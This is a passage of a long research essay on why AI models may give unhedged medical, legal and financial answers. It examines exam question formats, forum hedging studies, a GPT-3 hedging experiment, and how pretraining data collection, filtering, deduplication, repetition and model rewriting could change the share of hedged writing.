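The explanation has no hedges, and the doctor's note has four ("probably", "seems", "unlikely" and "may"). The note also covers the man's breathing, which is the most urgent problem in the vignette. The explanation omits it because the lead-in required only a diagnosis.

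### Why question writers leave out "may"

To keep exams fair, NBME tells question writers to avoid "may", "could be" and vague terms such as "usually" and "frequently". A candidate who knows nothing about a subject can still guess that "could be" is safer than "never", because a weak claim is more likely to be true.

The guide illustrates this with a bad question about memory loss in Alzheimer's disease. Two options include the word "never", and others include "could be" and "possibly". A shrewd candidate would cross out the two with "never" without knowing any neurology. NBME recommends removing both the extreme words and the hedges, which leaves short options such as the names of diseases.

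Many question writers are teachers, and NBME has noticed that they tend to make the correct option longer by adding qualifications and bits of instruction. In its guide, NBME also tells them to cut this material, because the extra length gives the answer away. An expert may therefore write a careful answer in a first draft and then shorten it to match the distractors.

Candidates can't express doubt either. NBME discourages the option "None of the above" and suggests replacing it with a specific one, such as a statement that the patient needs no drug treatment at present. The candidate still has to commit to a decision. "Order more tests" can be an option if the question is about the next step, but it is marked right or wrong like any other answer.

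Exam results help to identify questions with more than one defensible answer. In one of NBME's examples, 43% of the strongest quarter of candidates chose option B and 40% chose D, the intended answer. NBME advises against scoring such a question until an expert has reviewed it. This makes the exam fairer, but it also makes cases on which good doctors disagree less likely to be kept, so a collection of well-tested questions is a poor sample of medicine.

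### How often is "frequently"?

Some evidence supports the rule against "usually" and "frequently". In 1994, Susan Case of NBME reported a survey of 60 people who wrote questions for medical specialty exams. They read a list of frequency words from exam questions and said what percentage of the time each one meant.

They disagreed widely. NBME's *Technical Item Flaws*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the guide, reports a median answer of 70% for "frequently", but individual answers ranged from 20% to 80%, with the middle half between 45% and 75%. For more than half of the terms, the range within one standard deviation of the average was over 50 percentage points wide.

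These were experienced specialists interpreting words from their own kind of writing. If one of them writes that a disease is "frequently" painful, a reader can't safely turn this into a probability. A model that learns the word from many such writers will learn a blend of their meanings. But Case's survey gave the terms without a clinical context, and doctors might agree better on "frequently" in a sentence about a disease they all treat.

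Vague words cause the most trouble in true-or-false questions. A candidate asked whether pseudogout, a joint disease, is "often" painful has to guess how often the writer means. Vague words matter much less in the stem of a single-best-answer question. "Which of these values is usually increased in pseudogout?" has the same answer whether "usually" means 60% or 90%. NBME stopped using true-or-false questions, so writers of the questions that remain rarely need to say how often something happens.

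### Questions for lawyers and financial analysts

The NextGen Uniform Bar Exam, a new exam for American law graduates, began in July 2026. The National Conference of Bar Examiners gives about 40% of the exam time to standalone multiple-choice questions. These questions account for 49% of the score, according to the legal news site Above the Law (2025).

The old multiple-choice bar exam had four options and one correct answer per question. *The Bar Examiner*, NCBE's magazine, says the NextGen exam's questions have up to six options and one or more correct answers, though some still follow the old pattern so that scores remain comparable. *The NextGen Bar Exam Is Here*, a guide from the exam-preparation company Themis Bar Review, lists only two forms, choosing one answer from four options or two from six.

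An exam question with two correct answers leaves no more room for uncertainty than a question with one. If it asks which two facts would most help a client, two of the options are correct, and a candidate can't answer that it depends on the judge.

Legal exams also remove a source of doubt that is hard to avoid in practice. Laws differ between states, so a lawyer often has to ask where something happened before answering. The old exam required candidates to apply the generally accepted view unless the question specified otherwise. This gave each question one correct answer for all candidates, but a tenant who relied on that answer could be wrong about the law in their own state.

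About a third of the time on the new bar exam goes to longer tasks, in which candidates work from documents and write something a junior lawyer might have to produce. A good answer to these tasks can include "probably", as a legal memorandum can. So the exam does test whether candidates can express doubt, though not in its multiple-choice section.

In finance, the best-known exams are those for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification. Their multiple-choice questions have three options, and many lead-ins contain a standard phrase such as "most likely", "least likely" or "closest to". An invented example would be:

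> If the yield on a fixed-rate bond rises, its price will most likely:
>
> A. fall.
>
> B. stay the same.
>
> C. rise.

The price must fall, because the yield is calculated from the price and the fixed payments. "Most likely" is standard question wording here and expresses no doubt. A word list would still count "likely" as a hedge, both here and in the question about the weak man. A set of exam questions could therefore appear to have a reasonable hedge rate even if none of the answers contained a hedge.

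### MedQA and MedMCQA

AI researchers widely use two large public sets of medical questions to test models. One is MedQA, which Di Jin and colleagues released in 2020. It has 12,723 questions in English and about 48,000 in Chinese, drawn from medical licensing exams and practice material for the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English questions mostly follow the NBME pattern, with a long vignette and a short list of options.

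MedQA gives the correct option for each question but no explanation. It contains thousands of complicated patient cases, and nothing in the data separates a diagnosis that the findings prove from one that is only a little more likely than the next most likely option.

MedMCQA, which Ankit Pal and colleagues released in 2022, has about 194,000 questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. The questions average around a dozen words, and many ask for a single fact, such as which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy. NBME calls this type a recall question and no longer uses it in its exams, because it prefers to test whether candidates can apply what they know. A flat answer to a recall question is usually right, since saying that scurvy is "probably" due to a lack of vitamin C would cast doubt on an established fact.

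A model therefore learns different things about certainty from the two sets. MedMCQA answers are often flat because the facts are settled, as in a textbook, while MedQA answers are flat because the format doesn't allow any other kind.

Many MedMCQA questions also come with an explanation, often a few sentences in the style of a textbook and sometimes a reference to one. The writer starts with the answer marked correct and looks for reasons to support it, much as a judge writes an opinion after deciding the case. That favours a confident tone, though a good explanation of a difficult case might still say that the second-best option was also possible. Counting the hedges in the explanations, separately for recall questions and patient cases, would show how often the writers hedge.

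### The writer knows the answer

Exam writers who state answers flatly are not being overconfident, because they can choose the answer before they invent the patient. NBME advises them to work in this order. A writer assigned a question on diagnosing pneumonia, for example, starts with pneumonia as the correct answer, chooses wrong options such as lung cancer or a collapsed lung, and gives the patient symptoms that point to pneumonia.

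The guide allows writers to take ideas from real patients but warns against following a real case too closely, because real cases often have atypical features that could confuse candidates. For first-year students, it recommends classic symptoms. Questions for specialists can include a few atypical details, but the answer must still be clear to an expert.

The writer's certainty is therefore justified. The man with weak legs has Guillain-Barré syndrome because NBME's writers decided that he does, and no later test can show that he had something else. A writer who is 100% sure of the answer key is well calibrated, because the key is wrong only for the occasional badly written question.

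A doctor has to work in the opposite direction, from the symptoms to the disease. Suppose that 70 of every 100 real patients with the man's symptoms have Guillain-Barré syndrome. A doctor who tells all 100 that they have it will be wrong 30 times, even though all of them match the exam question, where "B" earns full marks.

The vignette also contains everything the candidate needs. NBME wants a good candidate to be able to work out the answer without seeing the options, so the writer has to include the findings that determine the answer and leave out most of what doesn't help. People who ask a model for advice don't select details this way. Someone might write "my legs have felt weak since Tuesday" without mentioning a recent cold, and probably wouldn't know whether their reflexes were normal.

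A model that answers this person in the style of an exam key copies the exam writer's certainty without the knowledge that justified it. The exam writer knew the disease because they chose it in advance, whereas the model has only the person's message, which may leave out the detail that would point to the disease. A question that asked for the most likely diagnosis would give no marks for the careful response, which would be to ask about the cold, list other possible causes of the weakness, and tell the person to get urgent help if the weakness spreads or breathing becomes difficult.

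## Do people who answer questions on advice forums hedge?

People who answer questions on forums hedge. In answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, five common hedges appear about four times as often as a set of common boosters. On a software company's support forum, 62% of posts contained a word or phrase from a list of hedges. Neither count separates out medicine, law or personal finance, and research on medical forums has mostly measured whether the advice was right.

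Forum posts are probably the human text most like a conversation with a model. Someone describes a problem in their own words, and a stranger replies knowing nothing about the problem beyond the post.

### How hedges and boosters changed GPT-3's answers

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, the source of the Stack Exchange figures, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) began by giving trivia questions to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and supplying the first words of each answer. After "What is the capital of France?", for example, they added "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's" and let the model continue. They tried 50 of these openings on 200 questions from each of three sets, and on 53 questions about capital cities.

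GPT-3 was right more often after hedges (47%) than after boosters, which are phrases that express certainty (40%). On one question set, TriviaQA, it got 56% right after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% right after "I'm certain it's". One might expect the opposite, since people who say they are certain are usually right more often than people who say they are guessing.

Verbs that presuppose a claim is true, such as "know" and "realize", caused most of the drop in accuracy. GPT-3 named only 14% of the capitals correctly after "We realize it's", but named all of them correctly after many other openings.

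The hedges mostly didn't improve on asking the question plainly. GPT-3 scored 63% on TriviaQA with no opening, and only one opening, "Online says it's", did better, at 66%. The seven best openings on TriviaQA all named a source. One of them was "Wikipedia confirms it's", which Zhou and colleagues class as a booster, although they class "Wikipedia says it's" as a hedge. Some of the apparent benefit of hedging may therefore have come from mentioning a source.

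Zhou and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 was less accurate after phrases to which it assigned low probability, and found no correlation. Hedges didn't raise the probability it gave its correct answers either, and on three of the four sets that probability was slightly lower after a hedge than after a booster.

Five of the six models tested on TriviaQA did better after hedges. The gap was 7.6 percentage points in the largest GPT-3 model and 2.9 in GPT-4, the strongest model.

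### Who hedges on Stack Exchange?

To look for a cause, Zhou and colleagues counted twelve phrases in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a public collection of training text from 2020. They counted questions and answers separately. The table groups similar phrases and leaves out "evidently it's", which almost nobody used.

| Phrase | Questions, per million words | Answers, per million words |
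|---|---|---|
| I think | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| It should be | 34.3 | 68.2 |
| It could be, it might be, maybe it's | 25.8 | 65.3 |
| **All hedges** | **222.3** | **436.2** |
| I know | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| I'm sure, I am sure | 25.1 | 19.5 |
| I'm certain, I am certain | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| It must be | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| **All boosters** | **279.6** | **103.7** |

People who answered questions used about twice as many hedges per million words as people who asked them, and fewer than half as many boosters. Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have been imitating this pattern. If "I'm sure" mostly appears in posts by people with a problem, a model might associate the phrase with not having the answer.

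The booster figures only weakly support this explanation, because nearly all the difference comes from "I know". Without it, the rates are almost the same, 34.4 in questions and 34.7 in answers. Someone who writes "I know how to sort the list, but" is sure of one thing and about to ask about another. A search for "I know" also matches "as far as I know", which is a hedge.

The phrases closest to those in the experiment, "I'm sure" and "I'm certain", were only slightly more common in questions. That difference seems too small to explain a seven-point drop. Training a model without these posts would directly test whether they caused the drop, but Zhou and colleagues did not do this.

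The difference in hedging is more robust, because hedges were still more than twice as frequent per word in answers when "I think" was excluded. But questions on Stack Exchange are longer than answers, which affects any rate per word. The gap is much smaller when counted by post, with 64 hedges per 1,000 answers and 51 per 1,000 questions.

These figures can't show whether people on forums hedge more than doctors or judges do, because Zhou and colleagues searched for just five phrases and left out "may", "probably" and "seems". Their rate of 0.44 per 1,000 words in answers therefore isn't comparable with the 14.86 that Kozubíková Šandová found in British medical articles.

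### When "I'm sure" doesn't mean sure

Zhou and colleagues also read samples of questions containing "I'm sure" and answers containing "I think" to see how people used the phrases. In 34 cases, writers used "I'm sure" to show that they belonged to the group or to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In another 22, they used it to rule something out, so that readers would look for the fault elsewhere.

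In 25 cases, "I think" politely introduced an instruction or correction, as in "I think you meant to write". The person answering could see the typing mistake and probably had no doubt about it. Myers found the same kind of politeness in biology articles.

Zhou and colleagues added percentages to the prompts, such as "I'm 90% sure it's", and found that the model's accuracy usually peaked when the stated confidence was between 70% and 90% and fell when it was 100%. They also read 100 uses of "100%" on Stack Exchange, half from questions and half from answers. People had negated the phrase in 44 of them, and only three expressed complete certainty. If a model was trained on these posts, many of its examples of "100%" would have come from sentences like "I'm not 100% sure".

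In a smaller experiment, they used worked examples to teach GPT-3 to add a hedge when it gave the right answer a low probability. On new questions, it was right 74% of the time when it hedged and 83% when it didn't, so the hedges carried some information. When they taught it to add boosters to its more probable answers, it was right about 79% of the time with or without one.

Stack Exchange is largely technical, which limits what these counts show about professional advice. A programmer can often test suggested code within a minute, but a tenant who follows bad legal advice may not find out for months. The models are also old. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) studies models' own reluctance to express uncertainty rather than hedges in prompts.

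### Health forums

Mamani Sanchez and Vogel (2013), in *IMHO*, also studied a technical subject but counted hedges more broadly than Zhou and colleagues. They searched 172,253 posts from a software company's support forum for 185 words and phrases, including abbreviations such as "IMHO" ("in my humble opinion"). About 59% of posts contained a single-word hedge such as "seem", and 20% contained a first-person phrase such as "I think".

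The posts averaged six sentences. If every post were that long and hedges were spread randomly, about 15% of sentences would contain a hedge, close to the share in BioScope's medical and biological texts. The comparison is rough because the forum count comes from a word list.

Hedging rates from one forum may not hold on another. Reddit has thousands of forums, called subreddits, with their own habits. In 530 million Reddit comments from 2014, Pavalanathan et al. (2016) found that some subreddits had an argumentative style, with many epistemic markers and high certainty. Measuring the hedging rate on r/AskDocs, where people ask for medical advice, would require a separate count, and published counts are hard to find.

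Linguists who study health forums have mostly described how people word their advice, without reporting how often they hedge. Rentel examined three German medical forums in *Der Neurologe hätte die Nervenleitgeschwindigkeit messen müssen* ("The neurologist should have measured the nerve conduction velocity"). Some users presented themselves as experts, and some toned down their claims to knowledge.

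People also present advice as personal experience. *In my experience …* examines this practice in two mental health forums. "In my experience, the side effects fade after a week" can be true even if the side effects last for months in most people. The phrase "in my experience" identifies the source of the claim and limits it to one person, but many lists of hedging words would miss it.

There is more evidence about accuracy. In Cole, Watkins and Kleine's *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (2016), eight doctors and nine other people rated 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit, the parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. They scored each thread from 5 (best) to 25 (worst). Of the 78 complete assessments, 63 gave a score of 15 or better and only three gave one worse than 20.

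The raters disagreed most about the weaker threads. One thread asked whether a five-month-old was too young to expose to chickenpox. One doctor gave it 10, a good score, and another gave it 23. Doctors could therefore have disagreed about whether a reply that stated its advice flatly was justified or reckless.

Farrell (2018), in *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*, checked individual pieces of advice on two parenting sites against medical reference works.

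| | BabyCenter | What to Expect |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 74 | 131 |
| Replies | 113 | 650 |
| Advice that agreed with the evidence | 54.1% | 47.2% |
| Advice the evidence contradicted | 16.2% | 6.3% |
| Replies that suggested seeing a professional | 26.5% | 13.7% |
| Replies that offered a diagnosis | 23.0% | 8.8% |

Farrell found no evidence for or against much of the remaining advice, which was often about natural remedies. Farrell, a librarian, made these judgements alone, so a doctor might have classified some of the advice differently.

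Many of these replies expressed doubt in ways that a hedge count would miss. "Take her to the doctor" contains no hedge, but a parent may write it because they don't know what is wrong. On What to Expect, 43% of replies offered support, made a comment or asked a follow-up question, and a follow-up question shows that the writer can't answer yet.

Uncertainty can also show up as disagreement between replies. The What to Expect questions had about five replies each. Farrell found that on most topics where someone gave advice that the evidence contradicted, someone else gave good advice. A parent who reads two unhedged answers that conflict learns that the matter is in doubt. A model that copies the style of either answer gives only one confident answer, so its user doesn't see the disagreement.

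### "I am not a lawyer"

On legal forums, people often begin with "I am not a lawyer", or "IANAL" for short. This disclaimer limits the writer's responsibility and gives readers some information about the writer's training, but it doesn't indicate how likely the claim is to be true. In "I am not a lawyer, but your landlord has to return the deposit within 30 days", the legal claim is still stated without a hedge.

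The deadline varies between American states, so "in my state" would have been a more useful warning than "I am not a lawyer".

A forum can also post one disclaimer for everybody. *Reddit Legal Advice*, a law firm's page about r/legaladvice, quotes a notice at the top of the forum that describes the advice there as "for informational purposes only" and refers readers to a local attorney. People may then feel less need to qualify their own replies, and anyone who copied only the replies would lose the warning.

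The forum's moderators include police officers and people who have worked in child protection, according to Vice, but specialists can't check every comment. In Stanford Law School's *Inside the Reddit Forum Where Panicked People Ask Strangers For Legal Help*, the law professor Deborah Rhode argued that lawyers had priced many people out of legal services. She wanted the profession to help these sites and teach their users about the risks of incorrect advice.

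None of this work measures how often the answers are right or how often they contain a hedge. *Crowdsourcing Justice*, an academic study of legal help on Reddit, treats the conversations mainly as evidence of how people understand their legal problems and what help they need.

Stack Exchange has separate sites for law and personal finance, but Zhou and colleagues counted the whole network together, so their figures can't show whether people who write about tax hedge more than people who write about databases. Anyone with the Pile's Stack Exchange section could repeat the search for the Law and Money sites alone, preferably using a longer list of hedges and checking by hand how "may" is used.

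### Do votes reward confident answers?

On most of these sites, readers can vote for posts they like, and the evidence is mixed on whether they prefer confident answers. If they did, unhedged answers would rise to the top of the page, and a developer who trained a model only on popular answers would include fewer hedges.

On the software forum, readers gave "kudos" to posts they found useful, and posts without hedges received the fewest. Mamani Sanchez and Vogel conclude that hedges help a post win approval. But their comparison doesn't separate hedging from length, and a long post is more likely both to contain a hedge and to explain the solution properly.

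Two larger studies suggest the opposite. *The Language of Approval* (Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan, 2025) analysed 11 million Reddit posts from 2020, allowing for the author's record, the subreddit and the time of posting. Posts with more tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", were very slightly less likely to score in the top quarter. An increase of one standard deviation in tentative words would lower a 25% chance to about 24.4%. The study looked at posts that start a discussion, not replies that give advice.

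*Expressions of Doubt in Online News Discussions* (Evans, Stavrova and colleagues, 2021) found that doubtful comments on *The New York Times* website received fewer recommendations. Comments counted as more doubtful if they used more words like "maybe" and fewer like "always" and "never". The finding may not apply to advice forums, because readers of political comments may recommend the ones that argue most forcefully for their own side, while a person with a broken computer wants a solution that works.

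In earlier experiments that Evans and colleagues also discuss, people tended to trust a confident adviser at first, but once they could see who had been right, they preferred one whose confidence matched the results. That could explain why hedges did no visible harm on the software forum, where people can try a solution and regular contributors build up a record. Readers of medical and legal forums get much less feedback, so they might rely more on confidence, but none of the three studies tested this.

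The type of hedge matters too. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator* describes research in which hedges persuaded best when they gave a personal view and suggested high likelihood. "I think this will work" should therefore be more persuasive than "this might work". "I think" made up 69% of the hedges that Zhou and colleagues counted in answers, so the most common hedge on Stack Exchange may not make answers much less persuasive.

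Votes are a poor measure of accuracy. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of five years of activity on 250 Stack Exchange sites, found that voters relied on shortcuts such as an answer's length and position on the page, especially when there were many answers.

Lu (2026), in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics*, asked 180 people to read a reply to a parent with a family problem and vote on it. Of these, 56 voted for it because they agreed with the advice, 47 because they thought it valuable and 39 because they liked it. Some groups saw versions in which the adviser also gave personal background or praised the parent, but Lu did not vary the hedging. The background made the adviser seem more competent, and the praise made them seem warmer. Readers were more willing to follow the advice when the reply included both, although the advice was the same.

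### The people who stay silent

People who don't know the answer to a question on an advice forum rarely reply to say so. Most replies therefore come from people who think they can help, which makes the forum's readers as a group look better informed than they are.

Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep part of a deposit because the carpet is worn, and 200 people read the question:

| Reader | Number | Share who reply | Replies | Typical reply |
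|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of the answer | 10 | 50% | 5 | "No, that's normal wear." |
| Has a rough idea | 30 | 10% | 3 | "I think that's normal wear." |
| Doesn't know | 160 | 0% | 0 | None |

Of the 200 readers, 80% don't know the answer, but nobody says so in the eight replies. The 5% who are sure write 63% of the replies. Nobody has exaggerated, and all eight replies could be well calibrated, so the false impression comes entirely from who chose to write.

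The example also shows why a forum can contain many hedges but very few admissions of ignorance. People with a rough idea sometimes reply, writing "I think". A model trained on such threads could learn to hedge an answer but would see few examples of someone declining to give one.

Stack Exchange's rules strengthen the effect. Posts in the answer section are supposed to answer the question, and moderators can delete those that don't. When people there admit ignorance, they are often the ones asking. In the sample of uses of "100%" that Zhou and colleagues read, phrases such as "I'm not 100% sure" appeared 14 times in questions and eight times in answers.

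Some people won't even vote on a subject they don't know well. In Lu's experiment, 22 of the 180 participants declined to vote, and one explained that they did not "fully know the situation".

If nobody knows the answer, a question may get no replies. Cole and colleagues left out threads with fewer than two replies, and Farrell left out questions with none, so their accuracy figures apply only to questions that somebody felt able to answer. Farrell suggests studying the unanswered questions, which could reveal subjects that the forum's users know nothing about. In training data, an unanswered question gives a model no example of how to reply.

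Unlike those 160 readers, a model can't skip a question, and if it imitates forum replies, it will write like someone who chose to answer. A doctor whose patient asks a hard question also has to respond and may well say "I don't know", but that conversation is private and seldom becomes text that a model could learn from.

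## How much of this writing reaches a model, and in what form?

Medical research articles and American court opinions reach models in bulk, because anyone can download millions of them. The least hedged professional writing, such as exam-preparation questions and current textbooks, is harder to trace because most of it is behind paywalls. Before training, developers also trim, filter, repeat and sometimes rewrite the text they collect. Each step could change the number of hedges in the training text, but nobody seems to have published a count of hedges before and after any of them.

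### From the Pile to Dolma 3

Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in the Stack Exchange portion of the Pile, an early open training set with unusually good records. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists the dataset's 22 sources and the weight of each.

Two newer datasets show how practice has changed. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered out-of-copyright and openly licensed text from 30 sources and trained two models, called Comma, on a mix of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes Dolma 3, a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from the Allen Institute for AI.

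| Kind of text | The Pile | Common Pile, as used for Comma | Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical articles and abstracts | 17.5% | 3.7% | Not listed separately |
| Research papers in other or mixed fields | 9.3% | 30.7% | 14.4% |
| Court opinions | 6.1% | 1.9% | Not listed separately |
| Company filings | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Stack Exchange | 5.1% | 13.5% | Not listed separately |
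| Books | 15.0% | 4.5% | Not listed separately |
| General web pages | 28.1% | 8.7% | 76.1% |

The 3.7% figure for the Common Pile understates its medical content. About 39% of the papers in its largest source are labeled "medicine", although a paper can have several labels. If those papers are average in length, medical research makes up about 14% of the text the Comma models were trained on.

Of the same papers, 0.5% are labeled "law". By the same estimate, the Comma models were trained on about 14 times as much text by judges as by legal scholars, who hedge more. Law papers tend to be long, which would narrow the gap.

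Finance is the least visible of the three professions. The closest thing to a company source in the Pile is a set of emails from the energy firm Enron, which make up 0.14% of it. The pretraining mix for OLMo 2, the model before Olmo 3, had no separate legal or financial source, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Companies publish their filings online, so some have probably entered these sets as web pages, but a list of sources doesn't show how many.

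No comparable list exists for closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *OLMo* (2024) notes that developers often withhold the pretraining data even of models they release openly, "let alone closed models". Outsiders therefore don't know what share of a closed model's training text comes from medical journals, whether its developer has paid for textbooks or question banks, or how many times the model is trained on each source. Applying the table's percentages to a closed model would be a guess.

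### Health, law and money on the web

Web pages make up three quarters of Dolma 3, so their content matters more than the list of special sources. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and by format. They had a large model label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to imitate its labels.

Health accounted for 6.5% of the text, finance and business for 7.5%, and crime and law for 3.1%. These topics are broad. Health includes wellness and veterinary science, finance includes marketing, and law includes policing.

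Judging by the formats, professionals wrote only a small part of this text. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of it and product pages 11.5%, compared with 2.7% for academic writing. If academic writing were spread evenly across topics, academic writing about health would be about 0.2% of the total. Academic writing is presumably more common in health than in fashion, so the true figure is probably higher. But most web text about health comes from bloggers, shops, charities and journalists, and the hedge rates of medical journals don't measure how often these writers hedge.

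These shares don't carry over exactly to Dolma 3, because Ettinger and colleagues greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software.

### Paywalls and copies

Question banks, current textbooks, analysts' reports and many journal articles are available only to people who pay. Hospital notes and legal memoranda are mostly private. The crawler that collected PDFs for Dolma 3 did not bypass paywalls, and it followed websites' rules about which pages crawlers may visit.

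Ettinger and colleagues also removed PDFs that linked medical details to a particular person, unless the document was a type meant for publication. That would exclude most clinical records that were online. They dropped PDFs that were more than 30% tables or 20% numbers, which probably removed some company accounts.

Kandpal and colleagues were stricter about licences, leaving out any work whose licence forbids commercial use or changes to the text. Open textbooks and teaching materials made up 0.6% of their mix, and the Comma models were trained on over 50 times as much text from research papers as from these sources. This fits poorly with the imitation hypothesis, since research papers hedge about twice as often as textbooks. However, developers who don't limit themselves to open licences may use many more textbooks.

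Paywalls often leave an article's abstract free to read. The Pile contained abstracts from 30 million medical publications, but its full articles came from an archive of fewer than five million. For many papers, a model's training data may therefore include only the abstract. Varttala found about as many hedges per word in medical abstracts as in whole articles, but abstracts leave out the discussion sections, where authors hedge most and weigh competing explanations.

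Copies of protected work can still enter a training set in several ways:

- **Pirated collections.** Gao and colleagues took 12% of the Pile from a copy of the books on a private file-sharing site. It mixed fiction and non-fiction, presumably with some textbooks.
- **False licences.** People sometimes repost a work under a licence they have no right to give. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering" and excluded several sources because of it, but they warn that some cases may remain.
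- **Study material.** Students post flashcards, lecture notes and remembered exam questions on ordinary web pages.
- **Public test sets.** Anyone can download MedQA and MedMCQA, and other websites may copy their questions.

Probably less text reaches models by the last route than it appears, because developers use sets like these to test their models and so try to delete matching text from the training data. Ettinger and colleagues did this for the later stage of Olmo 3's training.

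Developers can legally train models on textbooks published before 1929, because the American copyright on them has expired. These books would give a model plenty of plain statements about medicine, many of which doctors no longer believe.

### Removing boilerplate

After collecting web pages, developers extract the main text and delete menus, spam and duplicates. Ettinger and colleagues reduced 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by removing copies. In the remaining documents, they deleted repeats of any passage of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, and kept at least one copy. This removed 14% of the text.

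Many disclaimers are repeated across documents, including the standard warnings in company filings and analysts' reports. Deleting the repeats would remove many uses of "may" and "could", so the hedge rate of financial text would probably fall.

The hedges lost to deduplication would mostly be boilerplate, but the forecasts would stay because each is worded differently. A model could then see forecasts such as "We will open 50 stores next year" in many documents but the warning in only one. Short disclaimers such as "this is not legal advice" would usually survive because they are shorter than the minimum length for removal.

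Ettinger and colleagues report how much text they removed but not how many hedges it contained.

### Quality filters

Developers then score the remaining pages and keep those with the highest scores. OLMo 2's web text, for example, was the top 10% of a much larger collection, according to *OLMo-Detect*. The scores depend on what the developer considers good writing.

Wettig and colleagues compared two widely used filters. For FineWeb-Edu, developers asked a language model to rate pages for educational value and trained a smaller model to copy the ratings. The DCLM filter uses words and pairs of neighbouring words to give high scores to pages that resemble a set of examples, most of which are conversations with GPT-4.

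| Web text | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

FineWeb-Edu more than doubles the share of health pages and halves the share of finance pages. It could make hedges more or less common. It more than triples the share of academic writing, which contains many hedges, but it also quadruples the share of knowledge articles, the neutral, encyclopaedia-like pages that are closest to textbooks.

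A filter can also change the hedge rate within a genre. Wettig and colleagues tested the broader question of how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. They picked pages at random in the same mix that each filter had produced. The random pages gave 84% of the filter's improvement in test scores for FineWeb-Edu, but only 35% for DCLM. Most of the DCLM filter's benefit must therefore come from something other than broad topic and format, and wording is an obvious candidate.

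Dolma 3 uses the same type of filter. Ettinger and colleagues trained it on examples that included answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and two sets of chatbot conversations. If chatbots hedge less than people do, such a filter might give lower scores to pages full of "I think" and "might". Part of a chatbot's style could then pass into the pretraining text of later models, and a base model that rarely hedges would no longer be clear evidence of how people write. The forum answers might have the opposite effect, since people hedge when they answer questions on forums.

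Researchers have measured other effects of filtering. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines how 16 filters treat African American language. Several of those filters were trained to pick out text like Wikipedia or books. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) counts the names of people and places that filters remove. *Register Always Matters* (2025) sorts training text by genre, and its authors believe they are the first to apply the linguistic study of genre to selecting pretraining data.

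The closest work on hedging is *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), which includes counts of epistemic markers in samples of news articles, scientific papers, Reddit comments and old books. It compares kinds of text, not the same text before and after a filter. A before-and-after count would be fairly easy to make for Dolma 3, because its developers sorted web pages into 20 quality levels within each topic and released the data. Someone could compare the hedge rates of health pages at the top and bottom levels.

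### Repeating favoured sources

Developers often train a model several times on the text they value most. One example from Dolma 3 leaves out the worst 40% of pages on a topic and includes the best 5% seven times. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a late stage of training in which the longer versions of the data mix include question-and-answer text from Stack Exchange two or four times.

Repeating some texts in training changes the average hedge rate if those texts have a higher or lower rate than the rest. Suppose a training set contains equal amounts of textbooks and research articles, with Hyland's rates of 8.1 and 14.5 hedges per 1,000 words. The average is 11.3. If training uses the textbooks six times and the articles once, the average falls to 9.0.

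The Common Pile's training mix repeated papers and forums, as well as textbooks, to give them more weight. It included Stack Exchange and the main collection of papers six times each, and court opinions once. As a result, Stack Exchange rose from 4.9% of the available text to 13.5% of the mix, and court opinions fell from 4.2% to 1.9%. This gave the mix a larger share of text by people who often write "I think" and a smaller share of text that ends in a ruling. The last stage of training for the Comma models used only favoured sources, which did not include court opinions.

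Kandpal and colleagues chose these weights partly by training a small model on each large source and scoring it on seven multiple-choice tests. Exam questions can therefore influence which text a model is trained on, even if the training set contains none, because a source counts as good when it helps a model pick the right option. This method doesn't necessarily favour text with few hedges, and in this case the heavily repeated sources included some that hedge a lot.

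The Common Pile also exposes models to some of the disagreement on forums, which would have been lost if the developers had kept only the best answers. Each Stack Exchange document contains the question, all the answers and the comments, with the accepted answer first.

### Rewriting by models

Models now write some of the text that other models train on. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a shorter stage called midtraining, on 100 billion tokens. About 14% of that text was question-and-answer material that models had written, partly from Reddit and Wikipedia. One set, "Reddit To Flashcards", has 101 million items that average about 58 tokens, or roughly 45 words.

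Such a short format leaves little room for doubt. Imagine that someone on a forum writes:

> I think ibuprofen might be pushing your blood pressure up. It did with me, but ask your pharmacist.

A flashcard based on this reply might pair the question "Which common painkiller raises blood pressure?" with the answer "ibuprofen". That would omit both hedges, the personal experience and the advice to ask someone qualified. A more careful rewriter could ask whether ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and answer "possibly". Ettinger and colleagues tested how such data affected benchmark scores, but not what happened to the hedges.

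Kandpal and colleagues avoided text written by models because its legal status was unclear, so their Comma models are useful for comparison. If the Comma models also gave unhedged answers, deliberate rewriting could not be the reason.

### When summaries claim too much

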